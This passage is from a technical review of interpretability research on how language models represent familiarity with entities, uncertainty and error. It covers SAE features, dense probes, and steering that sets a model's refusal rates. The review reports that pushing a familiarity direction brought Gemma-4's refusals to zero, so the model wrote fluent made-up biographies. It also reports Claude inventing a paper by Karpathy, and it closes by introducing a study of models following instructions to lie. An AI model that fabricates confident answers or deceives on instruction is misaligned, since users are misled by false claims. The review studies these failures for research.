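Invented numbers make the arrangement easier to follow. Let the strength of the "can't answer" features be

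$$c=\max(0,\;2+u-k) ,$$

where 2 is the default, $u$ is the input from unfamiliar-name features and $k$ is the suppression from known-entity features. For Batkin, $u=1$ and $k=0$, so $c=3$ and the model declines. For Jordan, $u=0$ and $k=4$, so $c=0$ and it answers. If we set $k=4$ for Batkin, $c$ falls to zero and nothing prevents the model from naming a sport at random.

When Lindsey and colleagues activated Claude's known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, it sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

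Other interventions gave less similar results in the two models. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, whereas adding the unknown feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse a question about LeBron James. The known features had a weaker effect in Gemma, where they reduced refusals only slightly. Lindsey and colleagues think their results confirm Ferrando and colleagues' findings. The two models seem to share a familiarity signal that affects refusals, but it is less clear that the signal is connected to refusal in the same way in both. Differences in the strength of the interventions could also explain the contrast.

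### A familiar name and an invented answer

The circuit also suggests how a model can invent facts about a real person. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. The model declined to name a paper when asked about Josh Batson, who is less well known and is one of Lindsey's coauthors.

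None of the known-answer features was active for Batson. Several known-answer and known-entity features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough increased the activity of the "can't answer" features and eventually made the model refuse. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model recognised the name and wrongly guessed that it could answer the question. In the invented numbers above, Karpathy might have $k=2$, half of Jordan's value but still enough to cancel the default.

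The intervention supports only part of this explanation. It shows that the known-entity features were suppressing a refusal, but they also do this when the answer is correct, as with Jordan. The experiment therefore doesn't show what distinguishes a correct answer from an invented one. Testing that would require comparing many questions about the same familiar people, some that the model can answer from memory and some that it can't, to see whether the known-answer features differ. A single invented citation shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is.

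### How many prompts the method explains

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small part of what happens in the model. The researchers describe the cases as proof that a mechanism exists, and they suspect but cannot guarantee that it operates more widely.

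The replacement model can also produce the right output through a different mechanism from Claude's. Lindsey and colleagues test for this by changing features in Claude itself, but part of the test succeeds automatically. The procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer must agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in Claude's actual output, such as naming a random sport for Batkin. These changes required interventions that were very strong relative to the features' normal activations, which they take as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

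The graphs do not show how attention patterns arise, because the method copies these patterns from the original model. In Gemma, the familiarity features act partly by changing how much later heads attend to the name. If Claude had the same mechanism, the graphs for Batkin and Jordan could not show it. The two studies complement each other, because the Gemma study linked familiarity to retrieving facts and the Claude study linked it to refusing.

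### Familiarity and belief in a particular fact

We cannot use a familiarity feature at the last token of a name to determine whether the model believes a claim that follows. In these models, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. The vector at "Paris", and every feature read from it, is therefore identical in "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan". On pairs of true and false statements that are identical up to and including the name, the feature's AUROC is exactly 0.5.

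Reading at a later token would remove this obstacle, but the Karpathy example suggests that familiarity would still be the wrong quantity to measure. The model can identify Karpathy and his field, yet it had no reliable answer about his papers. Measuring familiarity also fails to detect misconceptions about well-known names, as in the earlier Sydney example.

Another complication is that the labels in the Gemma study depend on correct answers. If a model's training data included a detailed hoax about a footballer, the model might give the same wrong answer for each of his attributes every time. Ferrando and colleagues' rule would label him unknown, although the model has false beliefs about him. Such cases are probably rare among Wikidata entries, but they matter for anyone who wants to use the feature to find false beliefs.

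Familiarity is more useful as a check on other readings. A truth direction scores any statement, even one about an invented city, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that ordinary probes often confidently classify such statements as true or false. If the unknown-entity feature is active on the name, it would be reasonable to disregard the truth score. The song titles show that this check would miss many cases, and we learn little from an inactive feature about whether the model has a belief.

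The features could also be evidence that the model has a belief about itself, roughly that it can answer questions about this person. This candidate belief meets Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition fairly well, because changing the features changes both refusals and attention. It also meets their uniformity condition fairly well, because one feature covers players, films, songs and cities. Its accuracy is more doubtful, given the missed songs and the invented paper. Lindsey and colleagues are unsure whether their circuit reflects awareness of what the model knows or only a plausible guess based on the names in the question.

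Features for not knowing can also be active when the model does know. In an example on Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this research, a prompt led a Claude Haiku model to play a preschool child. This raised the activation of an "I don't know" feature, although the model could normally answer the question. The feature apparently tracked what the child would say.

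## A dense direction for familiarity with an entity

Researchers have also read familiarity from the residual stream without an SAE. Some months before Ferrando and colleagues published their study of Gemma 2, Gottesman and Geva (2024) did this in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*. They gave models the words "This document describes" followed by a name, and averaged the activations at the name's last token over three layers about three quarters of the way up the model. A dense probe then used this average to predict what share of questions about that entity the model would answer correctly.

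The data covered 3,472 entities with about five questions each. Across models such as GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2, the probe's predictions correlated with accuracy on unseen entities at 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for Wikipedia page views. When Gottesman and Geva trained LLaMA 2 further on Wikipedia articles about certain entities, the probe's scores for those entities rose and its scores for others tended to fall. These changes suggest that the probe does not rely only on how ordinary a name looks.

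### Famous, obscure and invented names

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) studied four models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The test set had 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names for each of four kinds of entity: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. For each name, Brzezinka asked in Polish who or what the entity was and requested a one-sentence answer. Brzezinka read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained a logistic regression at each layer to separate famous from invented names. The best layer reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 for every model and kind of entity.

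Invented names tend to split into more tokens than famous ones, so a probe could separate them by length alone. Under the tokenizer that the two smaller models share, famous athletes' names averaged 3.2 tokens and invented ones 3.9. Token count alone gave an AUROC of 0.68 with that tokenizer and 0.61 with the larger models' tokenizer. Length therefore separates the names to some extent, but much less well than the probe did.

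Brzezinka also compared famous athletes with obscure real ones, to rule out effects peculiar to invented names, and the probe still scored at least 0.998. Name length could still explain part of that result for the smaller models, where token count alone scored 0.69, but token count scored only 0.52 under the larger models' tokenizer. Writers and musicians provide a cleaner check because token count was at chance for both, and the probe still scored at least 0.988 on famous against invented names.

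The probe also separated obscure athletes from invented ones, with scores of 0.82 to 0.91. Either the models retain some information about obscure athletes, or invented names differ in form from real ones in a way that token count doesn't capture.

Brzezinka also tried two measures that use neither a direction nor a trained classifier. They describe how concentrated the activity is among the neurons of a feed-forward layer. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, one of them is

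$$\text{IPR}=\sum_i p_i^2,\qquad p_i=\frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2} .$$

This inverse participation ratio is 1 when a single neuron is active and 1/4 when four are equally active. The other measure is the entropy of the $p_i$. The better of the two separated famous from invented names at 0.95 to 1.00, and it needed labels only to choose the layer and the measure. Label-free measures did far worse on correctness in *The Confidence Manifold*, perhaps because an unfamiliar name disturbs the activations more than a false answer does.

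### Familiar names and unreliable answers

A model's familiarity with an entity is a poor guide to whether it will get the facts right. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each famous athlete and had Claude Opus 4.8 grade them. The 1.5B model got all five answers right for none of the 42 athletes, and the larger models did so for 2, 10 and 19. Under a more lenient rubric that tolerated omissions and truncated answers, the four counts were 6, 16, 24 and 33. The familiarity probe scored near its ceiling in all four models, so even the smallest model distinguished famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, though it added false details to its answers about the famous ones. Brzezinka acknowledges that scores this close to the ceiling cannot show whether familiarity also improves with model size.

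New probes trained to distinguish the famous athletes a model described correctly from those it got wrong gave erratic results. Where each group had at least eight athletes, the probes scored between 0.58 and 0.93. The same procedure scored 0.67 to 0.82 on shuffled labels, because it picks the best of dozens of layers using only 42 examples. The activations may contain a signal for reliability, but this test is too small to establish that.

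Semantic entropy, computed from the five sampled answers, did worse than the probe on familiarity (0.71 to 0.83). Brzezinka argues that it is better on correctness, where it scored 0.78 to 0.87. That figure covers all 126 athletes, though, including the 84 obscure and invented ones, whose answers are presumably nearly all wrong. For the 11B model, a perfect detector of fame that knew nothing about individual answers would score

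$$\frac{84+\tfrac12\cdot 23}{107}\approx0.89 ,$$

since 84 of the 107 athletes with wrong answers are not famous and the other 23 tie with the 19 correct ones. Semantic entropy scored 0.87 on this model. Its success on the mixed set therefore does not show that it reads reliability any better than a familiarity detector would.

The Bielik models almost never used the signal to decline to answer. Among 2,520 answers about athletes, Brzezinka found two refusals and one hedge. The request for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged refusals, but Google's Gemma-4-12B received the same prompts and refused all five times it was asked about each of 28 obscure athletes, 24 invented ones and 7 famous ones.

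### Does the score follow popularity?

Famous names are easy to distinguish from invented ones. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) used names from the whole range of popularity, with 1,200 real Polish entities split into ten equal groups by page views on Polish Wikipedia, plus 240 invented ones. It tested twelve models, including Bielik, the Polish PLLuM family, Gemma-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3. A logistic regression learned to separate the three most popular groups from the invented names, and its predicted probability that a name was real served as the familiarity score for every entity.

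Among the real names, this score's Spearman correlation with popularity was 0.28 to 0.57 in the Bielik and PLLuM models and at most 0.11 in Gemma-4 and Qwen3. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 when they agree and 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives the largest model of each family. The AUROCs in the table come from a separate probe, tested on names left out of its training.

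| Model | Real against invented (AUROC) | Popularity (Spearman) | Refusals in 1,600 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.934 | 0.567 | 0 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.903 | 0.277 | 0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.871 | 0.092 | 779 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.859 | 0.111 | 0 |

Training on Polish text seems to matter more than size. PLLuM-8B is Llama-3.1-8B with further training on Polish, and its score went from 0.19 to 0.36. PLLuM-12B was built the same way from Mistral-NeMo-12B, which scored 0.10 before the Polish training. These before-and-after pairs are better evidence than comparisons between model families, which differ in many other ways.

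The low correlations in Gemma-4 and Qwen3 make it somewhat unclear what their probes measure. If a probe separates real from invented names but scores a village footballer about as high as a national star, it may be responding to the form of the names. A classifier given only the names' letter sequences reached 0.786, not far below the 0.859 for Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B also gave mostly correct answers for only 7 of 240 real entities, so its probe had little recallable knowledge to detect.

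Changing the language of the question had little effect in Bielik. A probe trained with Polish questions kept 98 to 100% of its AUROC on English questions about names it had not seen. In Gemma-4, the probe kept 74 to 93%, and these percentages understate the loss because random guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5.

### Steering refusals in Gemma-4-12B

Brzezinka then tested whether a single dense direction could change refusals, using Gemma-4-12B and the athletes from the Bielik study. The direction $d$ was the mean activation for famous athletes minus the mean for obscure and invented ones at layer 30, scaled to length 1. During generation, Brzezinka added it at every token:

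$$h\;\rightarrow\;h+\alpha\,\frac{\|h\|}{\sqrt{3840}}\,d ,$$

where $h$ is the residual stream vector and 3,840 is its number of entries. The table shows the share of athletes for whom the model refused.

| Athletes | No steering | Towards familiar, $\alpha=8$ | Towards unfamiliar, $\alpha=-24$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Obscure | 0.81 | 0.00 | no figure given |
| Invented | 0.64 | 0.00 | no figure given |

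For the obscure and invented athletes together, the refusal rate fell from 0.73 to 0.00, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people it knew nothing about. Brzezinka reports that steering the model towards unfamiliar on these athletes also raised refusals to their maximum, but gives no figures. The added vectors were fairly short. Dividing $\alpha$ by $\sqrt{3840}\approx62$ gives their length as a share of the residual stream vector's, which was 13% at $\alpha=8$ and 39% at $\alpha=-24$. The SAE directions added to Gemma 2 were about twice as long as the residual stream vector. However, the dense direction was added at every token, so the lengths alone do not show that it was more efficient.

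Random directions of the same length produced no refusals, but at the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect, they reduced every output to nonsense, which cannot contain a refusal. This control therefore shows only that the familiarity direction disrupts the model's output less than random directions do.

A harder objection is that the direction may partly encode refusal itself. The model refused 24% of the time for famous athletes and 73% for the others, and Brzezinka read the activations where it was about to reply. If $r$ is the average difference between activations that precede a refusal and those that don't, the difference in means contains roughly

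$$(0.24-0.73)\,r\approx-0.49\,r .$$

Subtracting the direction would then promote refusal directly. Some evidence suggests otherwise. Among the obscure and invented athletes, familiarity scores from the middle layers barely predicted which ones the model would refuse (AUROC about 0.6), while scores from late layers predicted it with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Brzezinka also found a cosine of only −0.14 between the familiarity direction and a refusal direction, but the refusal direction came from layer 44, and directions can change between layers. Ferrando and colleagues avoided the problem by finding their features in a base model that had not yet learned to refuse.

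Brzezinka also steered on the same athletes that had supplied the direction. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, tested their direction on separate questions. They took 64 pairs of questions that differ only in the entity, such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and the same question about an invented novel, and computed the difference in mean activations at the last token. On 128 other pairs, adding this direction in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B made the model abstain more often, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. Random vectors had no effect. Directions from ambiguous and harmful questions also influenced abstention on unknown entities, so the vectors probably share a component for abstaining in general.

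### Before or after the answer

A familiarity probe needs only one pass through the prompt, so a system can use it to decide whether to send a question to a search tool before the model writes anything. Brzezinka compared the probe with semantic entropy and with three detectors that read activations from the finished answer. In all four models tested, the probe beat the best detector that used answers by 0.14 to 0.30 at telling real entities from invented ones. However, the probe was trained for this task, and Brzezinka had to adapt the other detectors.

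Semantic entropy was the most consistent method for detecting wrong answers about real entities, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.81. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.41 in Gemma-4-12B to 0.91 in Qwen3-14B. Neither extreme is strong evidence, because the judge mostly counted Gemma's refusals as correct, and Qwen's score is based on only seven entities with mostly correct answers.

Another way to compare detectors is to measure the error rate when a model answers only the questions each detector rates safest. Averaged over every possible cut-off and all four models, the error was 0.71 with semantic entropy and 0.80 with the probe. Most of that gap comes from Gemma's refusals. Without Gemma, the averages are 0.817 with semantic entropy and 0.825 with the probe, and the other three detectors have higher errors than both.

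It is less clear that the probe improves on looking up an entity's popularity. Brzezinka reports that it did in Bielik-11B, but the printed errors are 0.662 for the probe and 0.606 for page views, so page views did better unless the figures are swapped. In a separate regression, familiarity helped predict errors after controlling for page views and entity type.

### Asking the model whom it knows

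It would be simpler to ask the model how familiar it is with an entity. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, tested this with NameRank, which scores how widely language models recognise a name. The score is the share of 36 models that state a specific, correct fact about the entity that the question did not give away. They then showed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro thousands of pairs of names and asked each model which name it knew more about. They used the choices to estimate a strength $s_i$ for every name, where a model picks name $i$ over name $j$ with probability $s_i/(s_i+s_j)$, leaving ties aside.

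The resulting rankings followed general fame. They correlated at 0.72 to 0.76 with the share of the 36 models that knew each entity, but at about zero with the model's own scores on the entities it knew. The rankings from the three companies' models agreed with one another at about 0.90. Li and Shi conclude that the models draw on a shared impression of who is well known rather than on their own knowledge.

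The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than the agreement between models. Each model's own score came from a single answer, graded by how much of a reference text it covered. A detailed reference is harder to cover than a vague one. Li and Shi caution against using these scores to compare how deeply a model knows different entities.

The models were better at reporting whether they knew a name at all. In 684 pairs of an invented name and a known one, they chose the invented name once. When a model had failed to recognise the more famous of two names, it claimed to know that name better in at most 9% of cases and often abstained, though each model had only 14 to 69 such pairs. Li and Shi did not read activations, so it is still unknown whether a probe would rank these names better.

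### What dense readings imply for SAEs

Averaging over 126 athletes gave a direction that could push Gemma-4-12B's refusal rate to either extreme. Researchers can therefore find a familiarity signal and use it to change refusals without an SAE. Like the search for SAE features, this method needed labels.

These results don't show that dense directions read familiarity better than sparse features do. The AUROC of 0.99 for separating famous from invented Polish names can't be compared with the Gemma 2 features' failures on song titles, because the models, entities and labels all differ. Ferrando and colleagues called an entity known if the model could recall its attributes, whereas Brzezinka labelled entities by fame, and the smallest Bielik model did not describe any famous athlete correctly in all five attempts. The sparse features were also read at the name itself, before the rest of the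 question could affect them.

The two methods may have found the same thing. If the difference in means pointed mostly along one or two SAE feature directions, the dense result would confirm the sparse one, and the dictionary would still help to interpret it. If the difference were spread over hundreds of features, the single features would be only part of a broader signal. Measuring this requires both readings from the same model at the same token, which neither Brzezinka nor Ferrando and colleagues attempted.

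## Uncertainty and error as separate sparse features

A score that measures only a model's uncertainty can still predict its errors, because models make more errors when they are uncertain. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with these results.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 450 | 50 |
| Uncertain | 200 | 300 |

A feature that is active on every uncertain question and no others is active for 86% of the wrong answers and 31% of the right ones. Its AUROC for errors is 0.77, but it does not separate right answers from wrong ones when the model is confident. A study that only compares right answers with wrong ones would not show that the feature misses all 50 confident errors.

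Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, used these four groups to look separately for SAE features of uncertainty and of error. The distinction also matters for belief, because a feature that was active on confident errors but not on uncertain answers might show that the model represents an answer as wrong while giving it confidently.

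### Two comparisons on four groups

Patel and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the model's probabilities for the four answer letters. They classed the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, and left out the middle half. They used half of the 14,042 questions to find features and kept the other half for testing. The SAEs, one for each layer, came from Llama Scope and Gemma Scope.

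The researchers looked for uncertainty features by comparing uncertain right answers with confident right answers, and for incorrectness features by comparing confident wrong answers with confident right answers. Both comparisons used the Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the ranks of the activations and in effect checks whether a feature's AUROC differs from 0.5. They kept features with p below 0.05 that were more active on the uncertain or wrong answers. The paper calls features that passed both tests "confounded".

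| Features that passed | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty test only | 700 | 7,766 |
| Incorrectness test only | 255 | 3,778 |
| Both (mixed) | 102 | 934 |

The strongest uncertainty features differed between groups by more than six standard deviations, and all the others by less than 0.8. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that an uncertainty feature may respond to something else that varies with uncertainty, such as a question's difficulty or subject.

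### How separate the categories are

A feature can fail one of the tests merely because a group is small. If the averages of two groups with $n_1$ and $n_2$ questions differ by $d$ standard deviations, the test statistic is roughly

$$z\approx d\sqrt{\frac{n_1n_2}{n_1+n_2}} ,$$

and it must exceed 1.96 for p to fall below 0.05. With the invented counts above, a feature with $d=0.25$ in both comparisons has $z=2.9$ for uncertainty but only 1.7 for incorrectness, because there are so few confident errors. It would count as a pure uncertainty feature although it responds equally to both.

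Conversely, a feature that only tracks entropy could pass both tests and wrongly count as mixed. This could happen because the confident quarter still covers a range of entropies, and the wrong answers in it probably have higher entropies than the right ones. Comparing each confident wrong answer with a right answer of the same entropy would prevent this.

Even that would match only the uncertainty that shows in the answers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a small Qwen model's sampled answers to a maths question agreed on a wrong answer, while the activation lay near a direction for uncertainty. Such an answer would look confident to anyone who measured only the output.

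Patel and colleagues checked how much the categories depend on the cut-off by splitting the questions at the median entropy instead. In Llama, 90.2% of the mixed features kept their category, compared with 38.7% of the uncertainty features and 7.5% of the incorrectness features. Mixed features went from the smallest category to the largest, growing 4.6-fold to about 470, while about 320 uncertainty features and 90 incorrectness features remained. Both problems above would contribute to this, since the median split makes the groups larger and widens the range of entropies within each.

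Chance may also account for some of the features. Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, which they list as a limitation. If the test is two-sided and features with the wrong sign are discarded, 2.5% of unrelated features would pass by chance. That is about 250 in 10,000 for the incorrectness test, close to the 255 pure incorrectness features in Llama. Only about six in 10,000 would pass both tests if the tests were independent. Both tests use the same confident right answers, which raises that number somewhat, but chance is very unlikely to produce 102 mixed features.

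Most incorrectness features became mixed under the median split instead of dropping out, so they are probably not all flukes. Many may respond weakly to both uncertainty and error. Patel and colleagues argue that the stricter cut-off isolates the cleanest error signal, but it also makes a weak response to uncertainty easier to miss.

Their data allow a better test, which is to compare the uncertain wrong answers with the uncertain right answers. Neither existing comparison uses the uncertain wrong answers, and a feature that responds to error itself should be more active on them than on the uncertain right ones. If the 255 features failed this test on new questions, there would be little reason to call them error features.

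### Removing the features

To see what the features do, Patel and colleagues set their activations to zero at the last token and added the resulting change in the SAE's output to the residual stream. Because the decoder only adds features up, this is the same as subtracting the contributions of the chosen set $S$,

$$x\;\rightarrow\;x-\sum_{j\in S}a_j(x)\,d_j ,$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$. The method leaves untouched whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. As a control, they ran activations through the SAE without suppressing anything and found no change in accuracy or entropy. With nothing in $S$, however, the formula returns $x$ itself, so this control could only have caught a programming error.

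Patel and colleagues first suppressed features one at a time, testing up to five of the strongest per layer in each category. Suppressing the most damaging uncertainty feature lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points in Llama and 8.7 in Gemma. These are the worst cases, although the researchers call uncertainty features "functionally essential". In Llama, 63 of the 160 uncertainty features tested could each be suppressed to reduce entropy without lowering accuracy. Suppressing all 63 at once lowered entropy by 0.38 and hardly changed accuracy.

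The 10.2-point loss came from layer 31, Llama's last layer. The residual stream there nearly determines the probabilities of the answer letters, so a feature there may encode part of the answer itself. For instance, if a model tends to choose D when it is unsure, a feature that promotes D would look like an uncertainty feature, and removing it would change answers.

Removing single incorrectness features had almost no effect. In Llama, 68% of the 137 features tested produced a near-zero change in accuracy when removed, and the average change was −0.03 points. The average change in Gemma was −0.01 points.

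Patel and colleagues selected the mixed features whose removal lowered entropy without lowering accuracy, 55 in Llama and 39 in Gemma, and then removed them all together. As a control, they removed an equal number of random active features that had passed the same screening. They report results on questions they had not used for the selection.

| Features removed | Llama accuracy | Llama entropy | Gemma accuracy | Gemma entropy |
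|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.91% | 0.824 | 67.65% | 0.529 |
| Random | 61.96% | 0.818 | 67.63% | 0.528 |
| Mixed | 63.01% | 0.205 | 67.85% | 0.278 |

Llama answered 77 more of the 7,021 MMLU questions correctly, a gain that is probably real. The same features also raised its accuracy by 0.81 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and by 0.70 points on RACE, a test of reading comprehension. Gemma answered 14 more MMLU questions correctly, which could easily be chance, although its accuracy also rose slightly on the other two tests.

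Patel and colleagues' comparison of screening rules shows that only the mixed features that pass the accuracy screen harm the model's output, though they conclude that mixed features in general do. When they selected every mixed feature whose removal lowered entropy, regardless of the effect on accuracy, they removed 86 features instead of 55, and accuracy fell by 10.78 points. As a group, mixed features are about as necessary to the model as uncertainty features.

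The contrast with incorrectness features is also smaller than it looks, because it compares a selected group of features with single ones. If the 55 mixed features contributed equally and their effects added up, each would account for 0.02 points of accuracy, which is no more than the average effect of an "inert" incorrectness feature. The two categories do differ in their effect on entropy: by the same division, each mixed feature accounts for a fall of 0.011, whereas removing an incorrectness feature raised entropy by 0.001 on average.

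Whether lower entropy is an improvement depends on whether the model's confidence was too low to begin with. Patel and colleagues don't report calibration, but the entropies place limits on it. If $p$ is the probability of the model's preferred answer and $H$ is measured with natural logarithms, then

$$1-p\le\frac{H}{2\ln 2} ,$$

with equality when two answers are equally likely. An average entropy of 0.205 therefore means that Llama gave its preferred answers an average probability of at least 85%, while 63% of them were right. Before the intervention, an entropy of 0.824 allowed an average of at most 76%, with 62% right. Llama was at most 14 points overconfident before the features were removed and at least 22 points afterwards. The mixed features seem to express doubt that is often justified, and a user might well prefer the unmodified model.

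In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that statistics computed from activations, including rank tests like this one, do not in general determine what an intervention will do. This makes the weak effects of incorrectness features less surprising. In four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, they used each feature's association with the model's output to predict the effect of removing that feature. When removal had an effect, these predictions had the right sign in only 17 to 35% of cases, partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. Predictions from the model's gradients had the right sign in 91 to 97%.

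### Predicting errors and declining to answer

Patel and colleagues also trained a logistic regression at each layer of Llama to predict from SAE features whether an answer would be right. Three mixed features in layer 18 reached an AUROC of 0.787, just below the 0.805 for output entropy. Incorrectness features stayed near chance in every layer.

The score of 0.787 does not show that the mixed features contain information about error beyond uncertainty, because a signal for uncertainty alone can score about as high. The feature in the invented table did so, with 0.77. The same objection applied to the unknownness feature in Gemma. Testing the three features only on confident answers could settle the question, as could checking whether they improve predictions that already use entropy.

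The researchers then used the classifier to select which questions to answer. The table shows results for different minimum probabilities of being right, followed by the result when the model had "I don't know" as a fifth option.

| Rule | Questions answered | Accuracy on those answered |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.30 | 89.6% | 65.98% |
| At least 0.50 | 64.4% | 75.90% |
| At least 0.60 | 52.8% | 81.29% |
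| At least 0.70 | 42.8% | 86.55% |
| Model's own "I don't know" | 91.2% | 63.67% |

The paper's headline figure is 81% accuracy at 53% coverage, but the model still answered 91% of the questions when it could choose "I don't know". At about 91% coverage, the classifier's advantage is 2.3 points.

A threshold on output entropy would have been a more informative comparison, and it would probably have done slightly better than the three features. If the scores of right and wrong answers are normally distributed with equal spread, the features' AUROC of 0.787 implies an accuracy of 80.9% at 52.8% coverage, close to the 81.3% Patel and colleagues observed. The same calculation for entropy gives 82.2%. The features can be read earlier, at layer 18 of 32, but this saves less than half of a single pass.

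Entropy may do so well here because every task is multiple choice and the model answers immediately, so four probabilities summarise all its uncertainty. After a long chain of reasoning, a model may have settled on an answer whether or not the reasoning was sound. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) tested this with medical questions. A dense probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.610, while none of five uncertainty measures exceeded 0.569. The probe's lead is small and its AUROC is low, but the result suggests that the ranking in Patel and colleagues' study may not hold for longer answers.

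### The same separation with dense directions

Patel and colleagues did not test a dense probe or PCA, and nothing in the four-group design requires an SAE. Let $\mu_{CR}$, $\mu_{CW}$, $\mu_{UR}$ and $\mu_{UW}$ be the average activations for confident right, confident wrong, uncertain right and uncertain wrong answers. Two dense directions follow:

$$\theta_{\text{unc}}=\tfrac12(\mu_{UR}+\mu_{UW})-\tfrac12(\mu_{CR}+\mu_{CW}),$$

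$$\theta_{\text{err}}=\tfrac12(\mu_{CW}+\mu_{UW})-\tfrac12(\mu_{CR}+\mu_{UR}).$$

If uncertainty adds a vector $u$ to the activations and error adds a vector $e$, these formulas return exactly $u$ and $e$. In the invented table, 86% of the wrong answers and 31% of the right ones are uncertain, so subtracting the average activation for right answers from the average for wrong ones gives $e+0.55u$ instead of $e$. If $u$ is much longer than $e$, this difference mostly represents uncertainty. Giving the four groups equal weight removes the $u$ term, just as using equal numbers of plain and negated statements removed the direction that flips with negation.

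*The Confidence Manifold* and most other studies of correctness simply contrast right answers with wrong ones. *No Answer Needed* (2025) does the same, using activations read after the question and before any answer. In models that say "I don't know" without being told they can, these replies correlated with a question's position along the resulting direction. The researchers infer that the direction also captures confidence.

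Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared probe directions for accuracy and for the confidence a model states in words, which can differ from its output entropy. In every layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the two probes' weights had a cosine below 0.04, and they conclude that the model represents the two signals separately. But they trained the accuracy probe on prompts that asked only for an answer and the confidence probe on prompts that asked only for a rating. Changing a question's wording can rotate a truth direction by nearly 90 degrees, so the difference in prompts may account for part of the separation.

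Directions computed as differences in means gave different results. The cosine between the accuracy and confidence directions was as high as +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it answered and rated its confidence in one reply. The degree of separation therefore depends on the prompt and on the method used to compute the directions.

PCA can also recover confidence if the prompt makes it a main source of variation. On the prompts that asked only for a rating, Miao and Ungar found that the first principal component separated high from low stated confidence in later layers. They needed labels to find the direction for accuracy.

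Dense directions can represent overlap as well, which corresponds to Patel and colleagues' mixed category. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) starts from two confidence directions in Gemma 4 31B, one derived from the model's probabilities and one from its stated confidence. From each direction $w$ it subtracts the part that lies along the other direction $v$,

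$$w_\perp=w-\frac{w^\top v}{\|v\|^2}\,v ,$$

and steers with what remains. Applied to $\theta_{\text{err}}$ and $\theta_{\text{unc}}$, this would give a direction for error that is at right angles to uncertainty. The SAE version has the advantage that researchers can inspect each mixed feature by looking at the texts that activate it, although Patel and colleagues describe the features only by their statistics.

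Dense probes sometimes find little error signal to separate from uncertainty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that in Gemma 3 27B, activations just before the answer explained 58% of the variance in the model's calibrated confidence. The same activations separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for calibrated confidence itself. The correctness signal that remained after controlling for confidence predicted abstention only at chance level (0.51). This result, like the inert incorrectness features, suggests that the model's behaviour depends far more on its uncertainty than on any separate representation of error.

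Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that separating uncertain errors from confident ones also matters in practice for a dense "unknown" direction. On questions about obscure facts, they classed an error as uncertain if the same wrong answer appeared in at most two of five samples, and as confident if it appeared in at least four. All five samples had to be wrong. The direction pointed from questions the model answered correctly in at least one attempt to questions it never answered correctly.

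Steering along this direction raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's abstention rate by 44 percentage points on its uncertain errors, but by only 5 points on its confident ones. The increases were 30 and 4 points in a Qwen model, and 18 and 2 points in a Gemma model. Random directions with the same side effects on unrelated text raised abstention on uncertain errors by 1 to 9 points. A probe for the same labels also flagged uncertain errors more often than confident ones, but it distinguished the two no better than the entropy of the first answer token did. Abstention in Llama rose by about 21 points across both kinds of error combined, but this average alone would not show how little steering affected confident errors.

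## Both methods applied to instructed lies and impossible statements

When a model follows an instruction to lie, its answer no longer matches the truth of the statement. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Xianxuan Long, Yao Fu and colleagues studied such lies with PCA, dense probes and SAE features. They conclude that the SAE features reveal a structure that PCA misses.

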